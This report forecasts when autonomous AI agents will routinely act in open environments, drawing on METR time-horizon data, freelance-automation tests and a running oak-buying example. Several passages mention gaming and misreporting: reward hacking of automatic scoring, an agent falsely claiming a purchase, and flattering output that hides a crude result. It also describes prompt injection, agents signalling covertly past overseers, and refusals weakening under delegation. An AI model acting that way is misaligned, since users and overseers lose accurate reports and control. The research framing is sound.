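# Forecasting When Autonomous AI Agents Become Routine in Open Environments

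## What counts as routine use of autonomous agents in open environments

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to pursue a goal, for example by running code, using websites or sending messages. Many agents work in places their operators control, such as a company's own software projects, while others work outside them. In 2025 the public could already use web-browsing agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and several large AI companies released new ones in autumn 2026. The Straits Times, in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Meta launched their agents, Dots and Muse, in September. Anthropic followed in October with a preview of Claude Duet, which works in the background across a user's apps and buys things online once the user approves.

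A forecast of when agents will routinely act in open environments without someone approving each step depends heavily on what "routinely" means and on which of several dates the forecaster has in mind. In the example used here, the owner of a small furniture workshop needs oak boards and tells an agent to find a supplier, negotiate a price and pay.

### What makes a system an agent

The workshop report *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes most current agents as having two parts. The first is a large language model, which on its own only produces text. The second is "scaffolding", ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. For the oak order, the model writes a search query, the scaffolding runs it and returns the results, and the model picks a timber merchant to write to. The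 loop continues until the boards are paid for or the agent gets stuck.

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose 30 products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* using criteria that included reliably making at least three tool calls without help and having write access to a computer, meaning that the product could change things as well as look at them. The oak-buying agent meets these criteria, but a chatbot that lists timber merchants and leaves the owner to phone them does not. The chatbot's maker may well still sell it as an agent, so a survey that only asks firms whether they "use agents" will count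 both.

### Closed and open environments

If developers built a practice market for the oak order, with twenty invented suppliers, a scripted sales clerk and pretend dollars, it would be a closed environment. If the agent paid the wrong firm, they could restore the starting state and run the agent again. An open environment is one the agent's operator does not control, where strangers supply input, other agents may be present, and actions have real and sometimes irreversible effects.

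On the real web, the same agent reads pages that strangers wrote, and one of those pages may contain instructions that the agent follows (an attack called prompt injection). The merchant with the best price may not exist. The agent's first enquiry may be answered by another agent, which the seller has instructed to get the highest price it can. The agent is spending the workshop's money, and if it pays a fraudster, the environment can't be reset to undo the payment.

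Some settings fall in between. Toner and colleagues note that an assistant's environment is simpler if it acts through a few structured channels than if it browses the web through its user's browser. Walmart has chosen the first arrangement for Meta's Muse. According to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* (2026), the agent enters through a gateway that Walmart built and controls, where it can search, fill a basket and, with the customer's permission, place an order. This still counts as an open environment, since neither Meta nor the customer runs the shop and the money is real, but it is much more controlled than a web of unknown sellers.

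### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels of driving automation are a later example. The most useful scale for AI agents is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role that remains for the user. The right-hand column applies these levels to the oak order.

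| Level | The user's role | The oak order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner runs the search and the negotiation; the agent suggests search terms and drafts an email on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Owner and agent split the work, and the owner can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the order, and asks the owner about preferences such as grade and delivery date |
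| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and returns only when it is stuck or reaches a step the owner has reserved, such as payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finds, negotiates and pays; the owner can read the log and press an off switch |

Per-action approval, in which a person must confirm each step before the agent takes it, belongs near the bottom of this scale. At level 1, the agent may propose an action but waits for approval before carrying it out. At level 4, the user is called an "approver" but sees only the exceptions. Feng and colleagues worry that users may lose interest and approve even these without much scrutiny, which would make the approval mainly a formality. They also think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and see a better case for it in a closed environment.

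In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade systems by how much the model controls what the program does. Their scale starts with a "simple processor", whose output has no influence on what the program does next. It rises through models that choose between paths, call tools and decide whether to continue, and ends with a "fully autonomous agent" that writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people grows as users give up control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. The scale is less suited to measuring routine use than to arguing about risk, because an agent that writes and runs its own code can sit at the top even if a person confirms every run.

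A single errand can also mix levels of oversight. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a payment tool for agents that requires a security check for every purchase. The agent assembles the order by itself. The user then reviews the items, the total and the card, and authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (The Paypers, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, 2026). The search is unattended but the payment has per-action approval, so anyone counting "autonomous agents" has to specify which of these steps they are counting.

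### Three thresholds for "routine"

Routine deployment means use that is ordinary and no longer experimental. The three thresholds below are this report's own, and no standards body has endorsed them. In each, "most" means more than half.

1. Most large organisations run agents that change outside systems without per-action approval.
2. Agents take most of their actions outside software engineering without such approval.
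3. An ordinary business deals daily with agents sent by strangers.

The first threshold counts organisations. An outside system is one that belongs to somebody else, such as a merchant's order form or a bank. A furniture group that lets one agent reorder timber unattended every Friday would qualify, even if its other agents asked permission for every action. The world could therefore pass this threshold while unattended action was still a small part of what agents do.

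Threshold 2 closes that gap by counting actions. It leaves out software engineering because programmers can test a change and reverse a bad one, so their willingness to let agents run is little evidence of anyone's willingness to let agents spend money. The result depends on which actions are counted. If reading a page counts, an agent that reads forty merchants' pages and then asks permission to pay has taken forty-one actions, forty of them unapproved. A log that counts every page will show the threshold passed long before one that counts only messages, orders and payments, but the narrower log is much better evidence about open environments.

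The last threshold concerns the businesses that agents deal with. A timber merchant may own no agent and still answer ten of them in a morning. The merchant cannot see whether each buyer's owner approved the message, so the definition leaves out approval. The merchant may not even know that the buyer is an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the products in their index do not, by default, disclose to third parties that they are AI, so a survey of businesses would probably undercount their dealings with agents.

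The three thresholds need not be reached in this order. If millions of shoppers use agents that ask for approval before every payment, merchants could reach the third threshold while large organisations are still well short of the first.

### Four dates that forecasts confuse

Forecasters also go wrong by answering a different question from the one asked. They could be asked when agents can do the work, when agents do it reliably, when people permit them to do it, or when most people use them, and each of these has its own date.

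The first date arrives when some agent completes the oak order once. The second takes longer, and an old test shows why. At the workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier tries the same agent had once got the book right and the branch wrong, and once got both right. It could do the task, then, in the sense that it had done it. Agents have improved enormously since, but the arithmetic of long errands has not changed. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, an errand of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an order of 50 steps comes out right about 61% of the time; it takes 99.9% per step to reach 95%. (This treats failures as independent and gives the agent no chance to notice and repair a slip,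 so it is too hard on agents that check their own work.)

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make independently of what the agent can do and where it works. Shopping agents in late 2026 support this view. Walmart's customers can either confirm each order or set a spending limit, such as $50 or $200, and let the agent buy within it, The Straits Times reported. The two settings give the agent different permissions but leave its capability unchanged. OpenAI's wallet launched without the spending-limit option, although The Paypers reports that the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set in advance.

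Even an agent whose owner trusts it completely may be unable to make a purchase, because shops and payment systems can refuse it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of using its browser agent to make purchases covertly, and blocked Muse from its site in September 2026. The Paypers notes that payment systems' fraud checks may also decline a legitimate purchase because an agent made it.

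A survey by the identity company Okta suggests that general use is still some way off. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 67% said they were unlikely to. Among early adopters of the technology, 62% said they would. These are stated intentions, and people often change their minds about a product once others around them have it, so the figures are better evidence of reluctance in 2026 than of how long it will last.

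The order of the four dates can vary. For example, a workshop owner in a hurry can give the company card to an agent that makes the correct purchase 61% of the time. Permission and wide use coming before reliability is the worst sequence for security.

### Why the date matters for security

The time for security work starts when researchers can study the dangers of a kind of deployment and ends when that deployment becomes routine. Researchers can begin studying these dangers in earnest once agents can do the work in a closed test.

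*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why this time is worth more for agents than for most software. It argues that security among interacting agents is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Suppose the workshop splits its errand between one agent that searches the web but cannot pay and another that can pay but reads only what the first sends it. Tested alone, the searching agent cannot lose any money, and the paying agent never reads anything from a stranger. Once they are connected, a fraudulent merchant's instructions can reach the paying agent through the searching agent's summary.

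The cases that most concern Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are harder to spot. Two agents might coordinate through signals hidden in innocent-looking messages, and an overseer who reads every word may be unable to detect them. Identifying the agent responsible afterwards is also difficult, because in most deployments agents use the login of a person or an existing service. After several rounds of delegation, the records may not show which agent did what.

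*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) provides some experimental support. It took models that refuse harmful requests when asked directly and arranged them in a hierarchy, with a principal model handing subtasks to subordinates. The models no longer refused reliably, even though no attacker was involved. This was partly due to "responsibility diffusion" (the study's term), and the failures included harmful tool calls that would have had real effects outside the test. But this was a chain of command within one system, which resembles the workshop's two agents more than a buyer and a seller who have never met.

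*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary agent is safe. The proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the first program finishes, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish (this is the halting problem, a classic result of computer science). If memory and running time are limited, a method does exist, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that the work can exceed the capacity of any realistic computer. The paper also shows that agents individually proven safe can still behave unsafely as a group. These results rule out a checker that works for every agent, but the workshop can still limit its losses by putting only $200 in the account.

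Because testing agents one at a time is not enough, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want researchers to design defences while the systems and their protocols are still being developed, instead of patching them after each failure. They compare this to an earlier change in computer security, from removing malware after infection to denying access by default and giving each program only the privileges it needs. But early defences may guard against the wrong threats, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say many of the threats they describe are not yet widely observed.

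Even so, there is a strong case for starting early, because companies are now making some choices that will be hard to change. Walmart is deciding how an agent appears in a customer's account, and OpenAI is advising merchants to recognise agents by a cryptographic signature on their web requests. A handful of companies can still revise such arrangements among themselves. Past the third threshold, a revision would have to reach every timber merchant. The merchant's agent and the workshop's agent would also be handling real money the first time they interacted, and nobody would have been able to test them together beforehand.

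## Controlled tests: how long a task agents can finish, and how reliably

Tests in closed environments give evidence about when agents will be able to do a kind of work and when they will do it reliably, two of the dates that forecasters mix up. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which its predicted success rate equals a stated figure, usually 50% or 80%.

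METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can act alone for 16 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. For the owner of the furniture workshop, asking forty timber merchants for a price is a short task done forty times. Haggling with one merchant is a longer task because each reply changes the next offer.

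### How METR measures a time horizon

The first step is to measure how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies.

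For the longer tasks, METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average. They had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and on most of these tasks they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating each other's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

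In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the whole measurement rests on a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. The objection has some merit, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and only successes count towards a task's length. If the people who would have needed longest tended to give up, the measured lengths of the hard tasks are too short.

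METR thinks its task times are more likely to be too long than too short, because the people it hired had no prior context for the tasks. On problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A job that takes a newcomer eight hours might therefore take an insider between half an hour and an hour and a half. METR advises reading its times as those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. In the oak order, that would be a competent temp on their first morning rather than a buyer who has known the merchants for twenty years.

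Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. Each agent made about eight attempts per task in the original paper and makes six in METR's current procedure. A program scores every attempt, and the researchers count it as a success if the score reaches the level of human performance and a failure otherwise.

When scoring is automatic, an agent may find a way to pass the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. A trick that the reviewers miss will still count as a success and lengthen the horizon. The workshop owner has no such reviewers, so if the agent falsely reports that it bought the boards, the owner finds out when they aren't delivered.

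The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

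If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from eight hours to sixteen. This scale fits the original data, where the logarithm of task length accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success.

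### The series from 2025 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). An exploratory analysis of models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time closer to three months, but Kwa and colleagues considered the data too thin to extrapolate from.

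In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The same models got different estimates because the test had changed, mostly its tasks and to a small extent the software that ran them. Because the older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new collection better overall.

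Measurements were still least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the length of the rest. The larger problem was that the test had few tasks left that the best models couldn't complete. To estimate an agent's horizon, the test needs some tasks the agent can finish and some it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

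In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. For a few months, the most-watched measure of agent progress could not reliably track further gains.

METR's next update came in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence on public models and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks far longer than those in the original collection. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, especially on work that a program can check.

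Others have tried to estimate task lengths beyond the 16-hour ceiling indirectly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of general capability, so his estimate carries the errors of both that index and the task-length scale he converted it to.

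### Turning doublings into months

A forecaster can estimate how long a 16-hour horizon will take to reach 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, by multiplying the number of doublings required by the doubling time. The number of doublings is log₂(160/16), or about 3.3.

| Period and task collection | Doubling time | Wait for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 212 days (7 months) | 23 months |
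| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 14 months |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days (3.6 months) | 12 months |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 10 months |

Counting from May 2026, a 160-hour horizon would arrive between March 2027 and April 2028 if the trend holds. The 13-month range comes from the choice among four rates, all based on METR's data.

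An error in the starting value matters about as much. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months at the 3.6-month rate. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, with good reason. All the models face the same tasks, so an easy batch raises every estimate together without changing the slope. But in the January revision, a change of tasks raised the estimates for old and new models by different amounts, and the slope did change.

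An agent's time horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Insiders work 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors, so the same agent's horizon is 5 to 18 times shorter when measured against them. Making up that difference takes 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A company should add those months to its forecast if it is deciding whether to replace its own buyer, but it need not if it is deciding whether to hire a temp.

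### From half the time to nearly always

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the alarm over Mythos Preview's result in May, Gary Marcus accepts that the model is very good at coding for its time. His main complaint is that the headline figure is based on a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. A workshop, for example, would not trust its bank card to an agent that buys the right boards half the time. Marcus adds that a claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart holds only at 50%, because at 80% plenty of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model.

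Can the 50% figure at least be converted into the others? The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way in 2025. Suppose an agent runs a constant risk of fatal error for every minute of a task's human length, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate then halves with every additional h of task length:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the earlier arithmetic of the 50-step errand in continuous form, with minutes in place of steps. To find the task length for a success rate q, solve for t, which gives t = h × ln q / ln 0.5. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, the model gives:

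- 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours
- 90% on tasks of about 2 hours 25 minutes
- 99% on tasks of about 14 minutes
- 99.9% on tasks of about 83 seconds

In the model, above a 90% success rate, cutting the failure rate to a tenth means cutting the task to about a tenth of its length. An agent that does 16-hour tasks half the time would do 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. The 99% horizon must double 6.1 times to grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours, which would take 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about three and a half years at seven months per doubling. So even if the trend otherwise held, agents would reach 99% success on a given task about two to four years after they reached 50%.

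Measured 80% horizons can be used to check the model. Kwa and colleagues give the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 80% horizon as measured |
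|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | about 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 5 h | about 4 h |

All four measured values are below the prediction, and Opus 4.5's is less than a third of it. (The first three rows use METR's original tasks.) Agents fail at fairly short tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant, but they also succeed at more of the very long ones.

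The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a workshop's agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours for errands involving regular suppliers and two hours for errands involving strangers, with equal numbers of each. Ord's model holds exactly within each group, and the combined 50% horizon is about 6.5 hours. A single constant failure rate would then predict 80% success on tasks of just over two hours, but the mixture reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1 hour 20 minutes, because the errands involving strangers tend to fail early. A few strange failures on very short tasks can have a similar effect by flattening the whole fitted curve.

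If this is right, the average horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a particular errand, and it would be more useful for the owner to know which group the errand belongs to. The two-hour figure is the relevant one for open environments, because strangers are their defining feature.

The mismatch also makes it risky to extrapolate to 99% reliability. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's logistic curve, drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% points, gives about seven seconds. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly forty, equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress even if horizons double every 3.6 months. No measurements are available to test which is closer.

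In response to requests for a 99% time horizon, METR has said that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. An agent has to succeed about 300 times in a row before a tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 99%. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same pace (in the original data they doubled every 212 and 213 days), and it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

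That is a reasonable guess about speed, but Marcus's point about the level still stands, because the 80% horizon can grow as fast as the 50% horizon and remain years behind it. The two also don't rise in step from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon went from 25 minutes to 27. Within months, Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80%. A forecaster who looked only at the 80% horizon in late 2025 would have seen a plateau and been badly wrong by the following spring.

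### Success on repeated attempts

Two different agents could both have an overall success rate of 50%. One always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Their horizons might be identical, but the first is much easier to use because its owner can find out which tasks it handles and delegate only those, whereas the owner of the second has to check everything.

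In METR's repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would succeed on 50% of single attempts overall. It would succeed at least once in six attempts on about 66% of tasks, but all six times on only about 34%. A company that shows customers the best of six attempts would therefore make the agent look much more reliable than it would be for a customer who needs six good orders in a row.

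The 34% is still far higher than it would be if each attempt were an independent coin toss, when six successes in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. This is encouraging for repetitive work, because if the workshop's agent has reordered the same boards correctly several times, it will probably do so again.

This is less encouraging outside the laboratory, though. METR starts each attempt from the same state, whereas a merchant may redesign the order form or run out of oak from one month to the next. Agents are probably no more consistent on a changing task than on an identical one.

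Having a second agent check the first may improve reliability less than expected. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation between models of about 0.73, or 0.40 after adjusting for task length. If two agents each missed 10% of bad orders independently, both would miss only 1%. With correlated mistakes, both would miss more, perhaps much more. These measurements come from models of early 2025 and before, and they concern doing tasks rather than checking them, but a business that runs two agents from different companies should not assume that their mistakes are independent.

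### What the test tasks leave out

Witkin's larger objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he can quote METR's researchers, who list several systematic differences between their tasks and real work. A program can score every task, which rules out most open-ended work. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. The oak order differs from these tasks on every count. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what of substance we can learn from the benchmark.

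That goes too far, because Kwa and colleagues tested part of the objection. They listed 16 features that make work "messy", such as novelty, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time, and gave each of the longer tasks a point for every feature present. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, losing roughly 8 percentage points of success per point of messiness. If the oak order scored four points above the average test task, an agent that managed 80% on ordinary tasks of that length would manage about 48%. (The relationship is loose. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length had left unexplained.)

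Progress was no slower on the messier tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. If that pattern holds more widely, messiness delays when agents can do a kind of work but does not prevent them from eventually doing it.

It is hard to say how much more widely the results apply. The average test task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison was therefore between clean tasks and slightly less clean ones. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, and that agents did substantially worse in later work when it judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests. None of the test tasks involves other agents, so the results cannot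 show how fast performance is improving when other agents are present. This gap matters most for the third threshold, at which an ordinary business deals daily with agents sent by strangers.

Few mistakes in these tests have serious consequences, which also affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. They classified 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. Trying something different after a failure helps greatly on coding tasks, where a failed command wastes a few seconds and the agent can try another.

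Some of the measured progress comes from agents getting better at correcting their mistakes, which helps less when an error is final, as with a payment. It is unclear how much less, because an agent that notices its mistakes quickly may also notice a suspicious invoice before paying it. A test could separate avoiding errors from recovering from them by ending each attempt at the first serious error. Time horizons measured that way would be much more useful for forecasting unattended purchases.

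METR has also measured time horizons outside software and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. Across all economically valuable work, it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase takes 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 23 months if they double every seven. If agents' horizon for negotiating with strangers were a hundredth of their horizon for writing code, negotiation would trail by two to four years.

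### Judgment without quick feedback

Kinniment and colleagues partly filled these gaps by adding work that no program can score. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. The newest models had still improved. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

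One explanation is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. An agent buying oak can compare two prices instantly, but it takes weeks to find out whether a merchant with no track record will deliver properly dried boards, and longer to find out whether the boards will warp.

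Trends in progress on hard-to-verify tasks are also difficult to measure. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a real gain, but nobody can compute a doubling time from it, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish. Tests are also using fewer, more elaborate tasks. When METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release, it used five tasks over ten business days, including a dataset of conceptual arguments and a restricted version of an AI research contest. Evaluators may learn more about a strong model from five demanding tasks than from 200 easy ones, but they cannot use five tasks to fit a curve like METR's from 2025.

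Forecasters therefore have a precise trend for clean, checkable work but only rough impressions of how agents perform on other work. The difference in performance is probably large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded 46% of the time on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, although Mythos Preview had already succeeded 80% of the time on METR's four-hour tasks that spring.

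## Trials on real work and in uncontrolled settings

Real jobs come with vague instructions, awkward files and a customer who can refuse the result. This may be one reason agents did so much worse on OpenAI's own research tasks than on METR's. Several groups have now tested agents on work that somebody paid for or needed. Most of these trials use real jobs but don't let strangers interact with the agent. A few give an agent money and let people or other agents bargain with it, which is much closer to the oak order.

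### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers have already completed. Most of the projects came through the freelance platform Upwork, and they span 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The agent receives the original brief and files and makes its own version. Trained evaluators compare this with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy one and still fall short of professional standards.

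In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, the figure first published in July. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 13 months the best agent went from 6 acceptable projects out of 240 to 99. Sampling error on the 41.3% figure is about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

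Better working conditions explain some of it. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. It capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If every Fable 5 attempt had cost the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that professionals charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget comes to about $360. A rise in reliability can therefore make an agent cheaper than a freelancer within months, even if the price of an attempt stays the same. (These sums leave out the cost of paying someone to pick out the acceptable work.)

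That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models, but on newer models it passed two to three times as many projects as people did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in its software, which current agents do badly. A workshop that has one agent approve another's purchases may have the same problem.

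The index also gives a reason not to apply METR's time horizon to remote work in general. Agents' success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. To forecast when agents will routinely do freelance work, a forecaster has to extrapolate the automation rate itself, and there is only about a year of data.

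The freelance projects in these tests also lack most of what makes an environment open. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with other people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure each brief was complete, so the agent never has to ask the client a question. Upwork made similar choices when it tested agents on 322 jobs that its clients had already paid for. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, it used only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone and a clearly defined scope. The 41.3% is therefore good evidence about whether an agent could complete well-specified work, such as drawing plans for a table, but weak evidence about whether it could handle tasks that involve other people, such as buying the oak to build it.

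### Why 65% is still a failed task

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the agents by the standards it applies to staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the two highest-scoring agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

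An order for oak boards fails if the delivery address is wrong, even if the thickness, quantity and price are right. If a task has ten independent requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each. This is only a rough guide because real requirements are not independent, but Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it.

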